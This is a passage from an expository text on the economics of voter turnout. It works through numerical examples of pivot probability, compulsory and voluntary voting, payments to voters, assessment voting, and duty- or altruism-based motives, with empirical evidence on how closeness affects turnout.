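Now suppose that voting is optional and that its cost is spread evenly between $0 and $20 in both groups. People vote if their cost is below pB, where p is the pivot probability and B is their valuation. If p is the same for everyone, residents along the route are twenty times as likely to vote as the others. Supporters of the motorway outnumber opponents nine to one, so the opponents cast 20 votes for every 9 in favour.

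The result holds for other numbers too, because the share of each group that votes is proportional to the group's average valuation. Multiplying that share by the group's size gives a number of votes proportional to its total valuation.

In fact p differs a little between the two sides. A vote matters if its side is tied or one vote behind, and the side that expects to lose is more often one vote behind. Its members therefore have a slightly larger p and turn out a little more. Krishna and Morgan show that this difference can never reverse the result. If the motorway's supporters were ahead in expected votes, the opponents would have both the larger p and the larger total valuation. The opponents would then cast more votes, which contradicts the assumption that the supporters were ahead.

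The extra turnout on the losing side does narrow the gap. In a large electorate, the ratio of votes is the ratio of total valuations raised to the power of two-thirds, so the opponents get 63% of the vote instead of 69%.

| | Voluntary vote | Compulsory vote |
|---|---|---|
| Expected votes for the motorway | 80 | 900,000 |
| Expected votes against | 137 | 100,000 |
| Chance that the motorway wins | 1 in 17,000 | Certain |
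| Total cost of voting | $2 | $10 million |

About 217 people make the right decision for a million, at a combined cost of two dollars. All of them are people who can vote for less than three cents. (If the motorway were also worth $200 million in total, about 40,000 people would vote, because a close result would be much more likely.)

Krishna and Morgan prove that as the electorate grows, the probability that the option with the larger total valuation wins approaches one. The proof requires that people's costs of voting reach down to zero and be unrelated to their preferences. The costs don't have to be evenly spread, because in a large electorate only people with costs very close to zero vote, and almost any smooth distribution looks even over such a narrow range.

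The result holds only for a simple majority. If the motorway needed two-thirds of the vote, its supporters' total valuation would have to be four times that of its opponents for it to pass. Under that rule, each vote against counts as much as two in favour. A vote against is also about twice as likely to change the result, because near the borderline it can turn a clear win into a clear defeat, while a vote in favour can only make or break a tie. Opponents therefore turn out at a higher rate, and the two advantages multiply to give the factor of four.

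In *Linear voting rules*, Grüner and Tröger (2018) look for the rule that maximizes total welfare when voting is voluntary and burdensome. They find that votes for the two options should carry different weights, with a default outcome if the weighted total stays below some threshold. They also find that standard quorum rules are not optimal.

People also need to know roughly how popular each option is. Suppose everyone values a win for their side equally, but X's support could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. A person's own preference is a clue to what others want, so X's supporters expect a bigger lead than Y's supporters do and have less reason to vote. In equilibrium, turnout is about 18% lower among X's supporters than among Y's, and X loses whenever its support is below 55%, which happens a quarter of the time.

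The 2012 draft states that the result survives this kind of uncertainty. That seems too strong given this example, though the mistakes occur only when the two sides are fairly close. In the published version, *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, Krishna and Morgan (2015) are more careful. They set conditions on how valuations, costs and the size of the electorate vary, and show that the option with the smaller total can win if these conditions fail.

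### When compulsion only adds to the cost

Another argument for voluntary voting holds even when everyone cares equally about the outcome. *Costly Voting* (Börgers, 2001) compares voluntary voting with compulsory voting and with a random decision. In its model, the two options are equally popular, everyone has the same stake in the result, and only the cost of voting varies.

Under voluntary voting, a person who stays at home gets their preferred option half the time, the same as with a coin toss, because the people who do vote are as likely to favour one side as the other. People who vote expect the benefit to outweigh the effort, so they do better than with a coin toss.

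Compulsory voting makes everyone worse off than voluntary voting. When more people vote, each vote is less likely to decide the outcome. Under voluntary voting, anyone who wants to vote can already do so with the same effort and a better chance of deciding the outcome.

Suppose 10,000 people have valuations of $1,000 and voting costs spread evenly between $0 and $20. If voting is voluntary, about 34% of them vote, and the average person is $1.17 better off than with a coin toss. If everyone has to vote, each person's influence is worth about $4 but voting costs $10 on average, so the average person is about $6 worse off than with a coin toss. With these valuations and costs, compulsory voting beats a coin toss only in groups of fewer than about 1,600 people.

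In this model even voluntary turnout is too high, because people ignore how their vote affects everyone else. Half of what a person gains from voting comes from breaking ties, which does the other voters no net harm because they are evenly split. The other half comes from turning a one-vote defeat into a tie. Among the other voters, the winning side then has one more member than the losing side, so together they lose as much as the new voter gains. The group therefore gains only half of what the voter gains, and the best turnout in the example is about 21%.

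Compulsion can also lead to worse decisions when a question has a right answer. Krishna and Morgan (2009), in *Voluntary Voting*, give an example with three people who all want the better of two options, X and Y, but do not know which it is. If X is better, all three see evidence for X. If Y is better, each has, say, a 60% chance of seeing proof of it, and otherwise sees the same evidence for X. When Y is better, at least one person has proof 94% of the time, but if everyone votes according to what they saw, Y wins only 65% of the time.

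With voluntary voting, people who saw only the weaker evidence vote less often, which leaves more of the decision to those with stronger evidence. Krishna and Morgan show that this gives better decisions than compulsory voting when voting takes no time or effort. When voting does take time or effort, large electorates get the right answer under either system, but voluntary voting takes less of it overall.

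### Why the result can come down to a coin toss

Börgers's conclusion depends heavily on the two options being equally popular. Suppose instead that 600,000 people prefer X and 400,000 prefer Y. Everyone has a valuation of $1,000 and, unlike in the motorway example, the same cost of $10, so nobody votes unless p is at least 1%.

If both sides voted at the same rate, X would be well ahead, a tie would be very unlikely, and people would stop voting. As turnout falls, a close result becomes more likely. But while X is ahead, a vote for Y is more likely to be pivotal than a vote for X, so Y's supporters have more reason to vote. Some people on both sides will vote and others stay at home only if p is exactly 1% for both. For that to happen, the expected number of votes must be the same for both sides, about 800 each.

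Turnout is then 0.13% among X's supporters and 0.20% among Y's, and each option wins half the time. Each would still win half the time if X had 90% support. Always choosing X would be worth $100 million more on average than choosing each option half the time.

Uncertainty about X's support does not help much. Myatt finds that higher turnout for the apparent underdog helps offset the leader's expected advantage. If everyone has the same cost and valuation, it offsets the whole advantage, and X wins only if it is more popular than people expected.

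The coin-toss result is a limiting case, and how quickly an electorate approaches it depends on the lowest cost of voting. The table uses the same 60–40 split and $1,000 valuation, but with costs spread evenly over a $20 range starting at the figure in the first column.

| Lowest cost of voting | Chance that X wins, one million people | Chance that X wins, 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 99.99% | More than 99.99% |
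| 10 cents | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| $1 | 97% | 85% |
| $10 | 52% | 50% |

The two sides can expect different numbers of votes only if their supporters vote up to different cost limits. When costs start at zero, the limits can differ by a constant percentage however low they fall. In the first row of the table, the limit for X's supporters stays about 13% below the limit for Y's, which reduces X's lead from 60–40 to 57–43. When costs start at $10, both limits end up just above $10 in a large electorate, so the limits are almost equal and so are the expected votes.

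When even the lowest cost of voting is above zero, the strength of people's preferences also counts differently. Suppose that X is worth $100 to each of 950,000 people, Y is worth $200 to each of 50,000, and voting costs everyone $1. X is then worth $95 million in total and Y $10 million. X's supporters vote only if the chance that one vote changes the result is at least 1%, while Y's supporters need a chance of only 0.5%. Both conditions hold when about 3 people are expected to vote for X and 11 for Y, so Y wins more than 99% of the time. X's larger number of supporters makes no difference because nearly all of them stay at home.

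### Paying people to vote

Krasa and Polborn (2009), in *Is mandatory voting better than voluntary voting?*, show that in a large electorate with a positive lowest cost, encouraging people to vote improves the outcome unless support is evenly divided. The government can pay voters or fine people who stay at home, which has the same effect on turnout. (Australia made voting compulsory in 1924, after turnout fell below 60%. At the time they wrote, the fine was $15 and turnout was above 90%.)

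Their argument depends on the people who stay at home, who are evenly divided in Börgers's model. In the 60–40 example, a vote for X that breaks a tie also benefits 600,000 other people and harms 400,000. The voter considers only their own gain, so too few of X's supporters vote. A tie-breaking vote for Y harms more people than it benefits, but paying everyone who votes brings out more of X's supporters because there are more of them.

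The payment can be small. Suppose voting costs people between $10 and $30 and the government pays $10.10 to everyone who votes. Anyone whose cost is below $10.10 then gains by voting, whatever the chance of a tie. That is one person in 200, or about 3,000 supporters of X and 2,000 of Y. X is certain to win, so nobody with a higher cost votes. The population gets a decision worth $100 million more on average than a coin toss, for about $50,000 in voting costs.

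Krasa and Polborn prove that the best payment approaches the lowest cost of voting as the electorate grows. They explain that the payment brings out a sample of voters that is small compared with the population but large enough to identify the majority's choice correctly. This closely resembles the lottery, except that the sample is made up of people with low voting costs.

Paying people to vote does not always help in small groups. In one of Krasa and Polborn's examples, 20 people have voting costs between 1% and 5% of the value they place on their side winning. If they are evenly divided, everyone votes without being paid. If about 60% are on one side, a few people stay at home, and getting them to vote does slightly more harm than good. Payments help when the majority is larger, because its members rely on each other to vote.

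How much to pay people to vote also depends on whether the aim is to satisfy the majority or to maximize total value. Krasa and Polborn give everyone the same valuation, so the two aims coincide. When valuations differ, a payment exactly equal to the lowest voting cost makes the lowest net cost zero. Krishna and Morgan's result then applies, and the side with the larger total value wins. With a slightly larger payment, some people vote whether or not they care about the outcome. In the motorway example, a payment of even 50 cents would bring out about 22,500 supporters and 2,500 opponents, and the city would build the motorway.

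*Is Compulsory Voting More Democratic?* raises the different objection that forcing uninterested people to vote adds random votes and makes a win for the less popular candidate more likely. This is a serious problem in a small electorate. If 1,000 interested voters split 520 to 480 and 9,000 others choose at random, the less popular candidate wins about one time in three. With a thousand times as many people in both groups, the lead is 40,000 votes and the random votes typically shift it by only about 3,000. In a national election, the objection holds only if the uninterested voters make mistakes in the same direction.

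### Voting costs that are neither high nor low

Making voting less burdensome does not always bring the result closer to what the majority wants. In *No Midcost Democracy*, Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada (2025) study an electorate in which some people always vote and everyone else votes only if the benefit outweighs the burden. Everyone faces the same burden and places the same value on their preferred outcome winning, and the people who always vote support each option in the same proportions as the rest.

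Suppose a million people, each with a valuation of $1,000, split 60–40 in favour of X, and 1% of them always vote. X then starts with 6,000 votes and Y with 4,000. The table shows the results of their formulas at different costs.

| Cost of voting | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Above $3.64 | X wins, mainly on the votes of people who always vote |
| From 45 cents to $3.64 | X may win, or the result may be a coin toss |
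| Below 45 cents | X wins, and at the very lowest costs everybody votes |

At a cost of $2, for example, enough people could turn out to give each side about 20,000 votes, and each of them would then have just enough chance of breaking a tie to justify the cost. But there is also an equilibrium in which nobody joins the people who always vote, because one person's vote can't overturn X's lead of 2,000. Gersbach and colleagues do not say which equilibrium people would settle on, so a cost in the middle range makes a coin toss possible but not certain.

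The danger zone has an upper limit because at high voting costs too few occasional voters turn out to cancel X's lead. It has a lower limit because at very low costs all of Y's supporters vote and still cannot match X. Both limits are inversely proportional to the square root of the population, so in an electorate of 100 million the zone runs from about 4.5 to 36 cents. In the electorate of one million, it shrinks to between 45 and 81 cents if 20% always vote.

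These costs are very low compared with the cost of a trip to the polling station. In the city of a million, a cost of $10 would fall into the middle range only if people valued the result at between about $2,700 and $22,000. If they valued it less, $10 would be a high cost, and the people who always vote would decide the result.

That works well only because the voters in the model are a perfect cross-section of the public. Krasa and Polborn find that when they are not, and enough people vote from duty to keep everyone else at home, the dutiful voters get what they want even if most people disagree.

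### Letting a random group vote first

Gersbach and colleagues designed Assessment Voting to get the benefits of a small electorate without taking away anyone's vote. A lottery picks a group of citizens, who vote first and receive a payment that covers the cost of voting. The organisers publish the count, and everyone else may then vote or abstain. The option with the most votes over both rounds wins.

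Suppose the first group gives X a lead of d votes. X's supporters have no reason to vote if X is going to win anyway. A supporter of Y can change the result only if the other second-round voters produce a lead for Y of exactly d or d − 1. Even if the expected number of extra votes for Y is just right, chance variation makes either total unlikely. The most that one person's vote can add to Y's chance of winning is about 1/√(2πd), so voting is not worthwhile when

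d > (B/C)²/(2π).

With a valuation of $1,000 and a voting cost of $10, no one votes in the second round if the lead exceeds about 1,600 votes, however many people could still vote. Total turnout in an ordinary vote with evenly divided support and the same costs is also about 1,600, because in both cases a tie beyond that point is too unlikely to justify the cost of voting.

Gersbach and colleagues calculate that the organisers need a first group of about 46,000 people to be 99% sure of reaching this lead when the public splits 52.5 to 47.5. With a split of 57.5 to 42.5, about 13,000 are enough. A group of 46,000 would spend $460,000 on voting, whether the country had one million or 100 million inhabitants.

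If the group alone had the right to decide, about 2,200 people would identify the 52.5% majority with the same confidence. The other 44,000 are needed only to make the lead so large that nobody tries to overturn it. That is a lot of extra people to include just so that everyone else can keep a vote they are not supposed to use. The sizes also assume that the organisers know roughly how divided the public is. If the split were 50.5 to 49.5, X would lead by only about 460 votes in the group of 46,000, and enough of Y's supporters might turn out to reverse the result.

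Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2019), in *The Effect of Handicaps on Turnout for Large Electorates*, extend the analysis to people who are uncertain about others' preferences or misjudge their own influence, and find that these people still don't vote when one side's lead is large enough. They compare the procedure with Random Sample Voting, in which only a randomly chosen group may vote. The two produce the same outcome if everyone in the chosen group has to vote. As a trial, they suggest dividing the Swiss population into ten representative groups. Each group would have voted first on one of the ten national proposals put to voters in 2018, and everyone else could have voted afterwards.

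In a real national election, many people would probably vote in the second round whatever the first count showed. Gersbach and colleagues say that such voters do not matter if there are not too many of them compared with the first group. But if 40 million people vote from habit, a first group of 46,000 would not decide the result, and the procedure would become an ordinary election with an early count.

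Assessment Voting also counts votes without regard to how much people care. In the motorway example, a first group of 10,000 would give the motorway a lead of about 8,000. With $2,000 at stake and a cost of $10, opponents would give up once the lead passed about 6,400, so the motorway would go ahead.

### Who can vote at almost no cost

Krishna and Morgan's argument and the coin-toss result describe people who reason the same way. They differ in the least that anyone must give up to vote. If some people give up almost nothing and are typical of their side, the larger total wins. If everyone must give up something worth a dollar or more, the number of people on each side matters less and less as the electorate grows.

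Very few people can reach a polling station at a cost of three cents, as the motorway example required. A postal ballot might cost some people that little once they have made up their minds, but even filling in a form takes a minute. A cost of zero is more plausible for people who enjoy voting or feel they ought to vote. But many of them have a cost below zero, so they vote even when they hardly care about the result, and their turnout is weak evidence of how strongly they feel about it.

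The assumption that voting costs are unrelated to preferences may be even harder to satisfy. When the lowest costs are zero, each side's total valuation counts in proportion to the share of its supporters whose costs are close to zero. If such people were two and a half times as common among the motorway's supporters as among its opponents, the supporters' $90 million would count as $225 million, and the motorway would win.

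When the lowest cost of voting is above zero, a much smaller difference between the sides is enough. Krasa and Polborn give an example in which the lowest cost is 1% of the value of winning on one side and 1.5% on the other, or $10 and $15 for voters who value winning at $1,000. The first side casts 17 votes on average and the second 8, and the first wins 97.5% of the time, however few people support it. They suggest that retired people might have lower costs than people of working age. If the two groups disagreed about pensions, retired people could win most votes on the issue without being more numerous or more strongly affected.

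A small payment makes this worse, because it brings out only the side with the lower costs. In an example from Krasa and Polborn, voting costs $10 to $20 on one side and $15 to $25 on the other, with a valuation of $1,000. The best payment, $24.80, brings out everyone on the first side and 98% of the second. So when costs differ between the sides, the best policy can be close to compulsory voting.

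There is some evidence that voting costs and preferences are related in practice. Gersbach and colleagues cite Kawai and colleagues, who estimate that minority, low-income and less educated voters were under-represented in the 2004 US presidential election, and that eight states would have had a different result if everyone had voted. Gersbach and colleagues also report that turnout in Spain's 2019 general election was 76% overall but only 6% among citizens living abroad, who face many more administrative hurdles. Citizens abroad may care less about the result, so we can't attribute the whole gap to these hurdles. But if the hurdles keep even a fraction of them from voting, low turnout is weak evidence that people are indifferent.

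## The view that people vote for reasons other than influence

About 130 million people voted in the 2008 US presidential election. If people had cared only about getting the result they wanted, with $1,000 at stake, the earlier formulas would give a turnout between 1,600 and three million, depending on how much the cost of voting varies from person to person.

So most voters must have a reason to vote other than the chance of changing the result to their own advantage. If that reason is a sense of duty, a large electorate can have high turnout without any special arrangement. But people who feel that duty may want different things from people who don't.

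### Duty, self-expression and being seen to vote

With the term D that Riker and Ordeshook added in 1968, Downs's comparison becomes

pB + D > C.

D is what the act of voting is worth to a person, regardless of who wins. For someone with $10,000 at stake in 2008, pB was about a sixtieth of a cent, so in practice that person voted if D was larger than C. Neither D nor C depends on how many other people vote. If staying home would make someone feel $15 worse, and voting takes $10 worth of their time, they will vote in both a village election and a national one.

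Critics can fairly object that this explains voting by assuming a taste for it, but the equation still makes a testable prediction. If D is fixed, even a hundredfold rise in p should barely change turnout in a national election, because it can only sway people for whom D falls short of C by a cent or two.

D may come from the satisfaction of expressing a view, as football supporters enjoy cheering without expecting to affect the score. Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin suggested in 1998 that people enjoy voting more when a candidate's position is close to their own. Kaplow and Kominers point out that in a contest between two moderates, people with the most extreme views would then be under-represented, even though they may care most about the result. Candidates might respond by moving away from the centre to get their own supporters to vote.

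People also vote because they care what others think of them. In 2006 Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households in Michigan a letter showing who in the household and among the neighbours had voted in earlier elections, and promising an updated list after the next one. Turnout was about 38% among people who got this letter and 30% among those who got none. In 1996 William Harbaugh had asked why so many people lie about having voted, if they vote because they like it. Nonvoters who lie miss the pleasure of voting but still get all of the approval, as long as nobody checks.

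Social pressure also helps explain why postal voting, which made voting easier, produced only a small and statistically insignificant rise in turnout in Switzerland (Patricia Funk, 2010). Funk's explanation is that people could now stay at home without anyone noticing. The loss of social pressure was greatest in small communities. This matters when comparing turnout in small and large places, since villagers may vote more often simply because their neighbours are watching.

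### Voting for everyone else's benefit

An altruistic voter also counts what the result is worth to other people, and a larger electorate contains more of them. Suppose the voter thinks the right winner would make each of N people better off by an amount u, and gives each of those gains a weight of w compared with their own. Deciding the election is then worth about wuN to this voter. If nobody knows which side is ahead, the pivot probability is k/N, where k depends on how close people expect the race to be. The expected gain from voting is

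wuN × k/N = wuk.

In 2007, Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan proposed a model in which the size of the electorate cancels out. They took as given the probability that a single vote decides the election.

Myatt (2015), in *A Theory of Voter Turnout*, gives an example with 5 million people. A voter believes that the right winner would make every citizen $250 a year better off for five years, which is $1,250 each, or $6.25 billion in total. Even if the voter values a stranger's dollar at only one ten-thousandth of their own, deciding the election is worth $625,000 to them. If voting costs $5, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of deciding the result is better than 1 in 125,000.

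Myatt's rule of thumb for turnout shows whether the odds would be that good. With B equal to wuN, the rule becomes

turnout rate = wu ÷ (C × width of the polling interval).

In the example, wu is 12.5 cents. If polls place the leading side's support within a range of five percentage points, turnout is 0.125/(5 × 0.05), or 50%. With 2.5 million people voting, the chance that one vote decides the result is then 1 in 125,000. In an electorate ten times as large, the chance would be a tenth as high and the benefit ten times as large, so turnout would stay at 50%.

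The result depends heavily on how much people care about strangers. If the weight were 1 in 50,000, turnout would be 10%. Turnout falls less steeply when voting costs differ from person to person. If those costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10, the same drop in concern for others lowers turnout from 50% to about 22%.

Altruism cannot keep turnout high when everybody knows who is ahead, because as the electorate grows, the chance that one vote decides the election falls far faster than the benefit rises. Evren (2012), in *Altruism and Voting*, shows that the problem is general. In his model, only altruists vote, and people know how many supporters each candidate has but may not know what share of them are altruists. If those shares are uncertain, turnout stays substantial however large the electorate becomes, but it typically falls to almost nothing if they are known.

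The theory implies that a person for whom deciding the election is worth $625,000 should be willing to give up nearly that much to do it, and Evren concedes that few real voters would. He offers another reading, in which people use the calculation only to work out which act is ethical. They get some satisfaction from doing the ethical thing, and they vote if voting is ethical and the satisfaction exceeds the cost of voting. On this reading, altruism explains when people feel a duty to vote.

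The voter in the example must also think the right winner would be good for everybody, including the people who vote the other way. Myatt admits that this may be paternalistic. Suppose instead that the voter takes other people's preferences at face value, and 52% of the population would each gain $1,250 while 48% would each lose as much. The net gain is then only $250 million, deciding the election is worth $25,000, and the rule gives a turnout of 2%. So the theory works best when each side believes the other is mistaken about its own interests. That belief is common enough in politics, but it is a stronger assumption than mild concern for others.

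Some evidence suggests that voters think about other people. Evren cites research showing that the state of the national economy explains votes better than people's own finances do. He also cites experiments in which people who gave away more money were more likely to vote. Neither finding shows that anyone multiplies the national benefit by the chance of casting the deciding vote, and generous people may just have a stronger sense of duty.

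### Doing one's part in a group

In a theory that Timothy Feddersen and Alvaro Sandroni published in 2006, dutiful people consider which rule would be best for society if everyone like them followed it, given what the other side does, rather than what their own vote would achieve. The rule might be to vote if it costs less than $10. People get satisfaction from following the rule, and they follow it if that satisfaction exceeds their cost of voting.

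The calculation changes when supporters consider a shared rule instead of a single vote. Suppose a city of a million people contains 500,000 dutiful supporters of X, whose costs of voting are spread evenly from $0 to $20. Their rule is to vote if the cost is no more than $10, and X's lead is then equally likely to be anywhere from 50,000 votes behind to 50,000 ahead. Raising the limit to $11 brings in another 25,000 votes, at a combined cost of about $260,000. This increases X's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, while one supporter acting alone would increase it by only 1 in 100,000. The higher limit is worthwhile if a win for X is worth more than about a million dollars to the city, or roughly a dollar per inhabitant.

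In a country a hundred times as large, the new rule would bring out a hundred times as many people, and the calculation would give the same answer. The theory relies on a taste for doing one's part, so the complaint about D still applies. But unlike a fixed D, this kind of duty is stronger when the race is close or a lot is at stake.

Feddersen and Sandroni's model requires all members of a group to agree on the best rule, which is difficult if some care much more than others. In Evren's model, altruists decide individually, so they don't need to agree. Evren shows that the two models predict the same turnout in large electorates under the assumptions that make them comparable, so it is hard to distinguish them by turnout figures alone.

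| Reason for voting | Turnout in a larger electorate | Turnout in a closer race |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Falls towards zero | Higher |
| Fixed sense of duty | The same | The same |
| Self-expression | The same | The same, unless close races are more exciting |
| Social pressure | The same, unless people are less visible to their neighbours | The same, unless people talk more about close races |
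| Altruism, with the leader unknown | The same | Higher |
| Duty to follow the group's best rule | The same | Higher |

### Whether turnout responds to influence

People respond to influence in the laboratory, where they have a lot of it. *The Paradox of Voter Participation?* (Levine and Palfrey, 2007) tested a model in which people know their own preferences and voting costs but not those of others. Turnout fell as the electorate grew, and it was higher in elections that people expected to be close and among supporters of the less popular option. The model predicts all three effects, but fewer people voted in small electorates than it predicts, and more voted in large ones.

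Levine and Palfrey attribute these departures to mistakes. In the version of the theory that fits their data, people don't always choose what is best for them, but they do so more often when more is at stake. Suppose voting would leave someone $10 worse off and the errors are on a scale of $10. Under the standard formula, the probability that this person votes is 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. As p falls to zero, turnout approaches a floor above zero.

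Mistakes can therefore produce a large turnout in a very large election, as Levine and Palfrey say, but they cannot raise turnout above half. People who would be better off not voting still stay at home more than half the time, however large their errors. Nearly 85% of an electorate of 4.3 million voted in Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, so most of those voters must have had a positive reason to vote.

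Other laboratory results fit the theory less well. In the Osaka experiment on two-stage voting, group size had little effect, and supporters of the trailing candidate voted less often than the leader's supporters. In the experiment in *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, people predicted the result before they voted. Turnout was higher when they predicted a close race, as the theory expects. But turnout also kept rising with the lead people expected for their own side, whereas people who vote for influence should stay at home when they expect a heavy defeat or an easy win. This looks more like voting for the pleasure of joining the winners.

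Field experiments test the same idea in real elections, where p is thousands of times smaller. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment during the 2010 elections for US state governors, in which voters saw polls that suggested either a close race or a comfortable lead. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was, but those beliefs had no effect on whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relationship between the polls people saw and turnout. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of this evidence depends on how much the polls really changed people's beliefs.

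Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler studied an election that officials had to hold again after an exact tie. They told a random selection of voters that the new election would be close. This had little effect on turnout, and any effect came mainly from people who already voted often. Their paper also repeats Thomas Schwartz's point that closeness barely raises p, an effect he jokingly compared to a tall man's greater risk of hitting his head on the moon.

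Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, explain how such experiments could miss a real effect. News about a close race reaches everyone in the weeks before an election, including the people the experimenters told nothing, so both groups may have similar beliefs about how close the race is by the time they decide whether to vote.

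Bursztyn and colleagues instead studied how turnout changed after the release of national polls before 52 Swiss referendums. About 90% of voters in the canton of Geneva vote by post, and the canton records how many ballots arrive each day. The last poll usually appeared 11 days before the vote. When a poll was closer by one standard deviation, turnout rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points on each of the next three days. Turnout was still higher on the day of the referendum, so the poll did more than make people vote earlier. Before the release, turnout was no different in referendums with closer polls.

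Advertising cannot explain the immediate rise, because campaigns did not start buying more newspaper advertisements until the third day after a close poll. Across Switzerland, turnout also rose more where local newspapers gave a close poll more coverage.

The introduction of national polls in 1998 provides another test. Before then, people could judge the state of a race only from those around them, which gave them a good idea of it in places that usually voted like the rest of the country. In those places, turnout rose somewhat when the race was closer, but this didn't happen elsewhere. Once national polls were available, the relationship was almost equally strong in both kinds of places. This is good evidence that beliefs about the race affect turnout.

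The effect in Geneva is much weaker evidence that people vote out of self-interest, because it is too large for self-interest to explain. Suppose a close poll doubles p from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 100,000. For someone with $1,000 at stake, that makes voting worth half a cent more. If people's values of D − C are spread evenly over a range of $20, the extra half cent should raise turnout by 0.025 percentage points. The three daily increases add up to 1.2 points, about fifty times as much.

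Altruism could close that gap by making B larger. Greatly overestimating p could also close it, and Gerber and colleagues found that people do exaggerate the chance of a very close result. People may also find a close race more interesting, or feel a stronger duty to vote in one. Bursztyn and colleagues mention several of these possibilities, but their data do not show which is right.

The newest of these experiments supports them on the basic effect. In *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) telephoned voters in seven US states and described a whole class of elections as decided by either a small or a large number of votes. They avoided describing one close race because that might also change what people thought of the race in other ways. Voters who heard the small number turned out at a higher rate than those who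 heard the large number or an ordinary reminder.

Researchers disagree about which side's supporters a close race brings out. If people vote to influence the result, a close race should raise turnout more on the side that is behind. In Switzerland it did, as close polls raised turnout most in municipalities that leaned towards the trailing side. Bursztyn and colleagues calculate that somewhat different polls could have reversed the results of several important referendums. But they also cite a field experiment in South Africa that found more support for the bandwagon effect, people's preference for joining the side that is ahead.

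Comparisons of elections of different sizes give less support to the idea that people vote to influence the result. Kaplow and Kominers note that turnout in 2008 varied far less from state to state than the chance of casting the deciding vote did. Other studies report modestly higher turnout in close races, but heavier campaigning in those races may explain it.

If people voted for influence, local elections should also have higher turnout than national ones, but their turnout is usually lower. By the earlier estimates, a self-interested voter would need about 4,000 times as much at stake in a presidential race as in a state legislative race for both to be equally worth voting in. An altruist wouldn't need that difference in personal stakes, because a national election affects many more people.

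Where one party always wins, an altruist should have more reason to vote in its primary than in the general election, because the primary effectively chooses the winner and each vote counts for more when fewer people take part. Yet Kaplow and Kominers observe that turnout is usually much lower in the primary. One possible explanation is that two candidates from the same party may differ less, which gives everyone less reason to care who wins. But Kaplow and Kominers prefer the simplest explanation, that people feel more social pressure to vote in the general election.

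Beliefs about influence can probably change turnout in a large election by about one percentage point, while the Michigan letter about neighbours raised it by eight. Most people who vote in national elections would probably do so even if they knew exactly how small p was.

### Why it matters who votes

If D and C determine turnout, then turnout is a poor guide to whether the result matches what the whole electorate would have chosen. Kaplow and Kominers study this case by setting p to zero, so that people vote only when D is larger than C. If people's preferences are unrelated to D and C, those who vote are a representative sample of the electorate. As with voters chosen by lottery, a few thousand of them are enough to identify a 52% majority almost every time, however low turnout is.

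This removes the danger that people who vote for influence will cancel out the majority's lead, but also the advantage they gave to strong preferences. If 1% of each group in the motorway example always votes, 9,000 people vote in favour and 1,000 against, and the 217 people who could have made the better decision no longer have any reason to vote.

Strong preferences would count again if people who care more also feel a stronger duty to vote. But Kaplow and Kominers warn that the weights would not be exactly right. Suppose D is 1% of a person's valuation, so it is $1 for the motorway's supporters and $20 for its opponents. If voting costs are spread evenly from $0 to $20, 45,000 supporters and all 100,000 opponents vote, and the motorway loses. If costs run only from $0 to $5, the opponents' turnout cannot rise, but 180,000 supporters vote and the motorway wins, so making it easier to vote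 leads to the worse decision.

Kaplow and Kominers prove that when D and C are related to preferences, some combination of duties and costs would produce voters who want something completely different from the electorate, whatever the electorate wants. For example, suppose 60% of people prefer X, but only 30% of them vote, compared with 60% of those who prefer Y. Turnout is 42%, and Y wins with 57% of the vote. If turnout then rises by the same number of percentage points on both sides, Y keeps winning until overall turnout reaches 72%.

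Higher turnout does not always make voters more representative, either. In the next table, half the electorate prefers X. Voting leaves a person better off by D − C, which averages $10 among X's supporters and $2 among Y's. Within each group, D − C follows a bell curve, and the rows differ only in how wide that curve is.

| Standard deviation of D − C | Overall turnout | X's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
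| $5 | 82% | 60% |
| $20 | 62% | 56% |
| $100 | 52% | 51.5% |

As differences unrelated to preferences grow, they outweigh the difference between the two groups. Turnout in both groups falls towards 50%, and the result gets closer to what the whole electorate wants. Kaplow and Kominers prove that this happens in the limit, whatever the starting point.

A reform makes voters more representative only if it brings out the right people. The people it brings out are those for whom D was only slightly smaller than C, and they may be quite unlike the average non-voter. Suppose people's positions are spread evenly from 0 on the left to 100 on the right, and duty rises with position, so that only those above 60 vote. The average voter is then at 80 and the average non-voter at 30. A reform that brings out another tenth of the population brings out those between 50 and 60, and the average voter moves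 to 75. If the new voters had been typical non-voters, the average would have moved to 70.

The same difficulty applies to reforms that barely change turnout. Postal voting in Switzerland probably helped people with little free time and weakened the pressure to vote in small communities. Kaplow and Kominers suggest that both groups may have unusual preferences, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. They also cite a review of experiments by Enos, Fowler and Lynn Vavreck, which found that campaigns to increase turnout tend to widen the gap between frequent and infrequent voters.

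A committee that people volunteer to join can be even less representative, because serving takes more time than voting. Kaplow and Kominers imagine a committee planning a new laboratory. If the people who care most about architecture are the most willing to serve, the building may be beautiful but badly suited to research.

Duty could still improve decisions by affecting how people vote. People who vote because they think it is right may also try to vote for what is best for everyone, since their own interests give them little reason to turn out. Paying them to vote, or fining them for staying at home, might weaken that attitude. The small payments that worked well in Krasa and Polborn's model could therefore change how people vote as well as how many do, though how often this happens is an empirical question.

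A duty to vote also doesn't require people to study the question. Someone with a D of $15 gets that full benefit from casting a ballot, whether or not they know what it is about. Studies in which less informed people abstain, leaving the decision to those who know more, assume that nobody has such a reason to vote. If many people do, large numbers of uninformed voters will turn out.

Altruism is more promising here, because an altruist wants the right side to win and so has a reason to find out which side that is. In Myatt's example, research that was certain to reverse a mistaken vote would be worth about $10, or twice the cost of voting, however large the electorate became. That is far more than the one cent it was worth to a self-interested voter in an electorate of a million, but it would hardly pay for ten hours spent studying a pension reform.

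## Whether members of a small body inform themselves better

A sense of duty can lead people to vote without leading them to study what they are voting on. Members of a smaller body have more reason to study it, because each vote is more likely to affect the outcome. But a larger group has a great advantage when people make mistakes independently of one another, so a smaller body decides better only if its members learn enough to make up for their smaller number.

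### How much better the few would have to be

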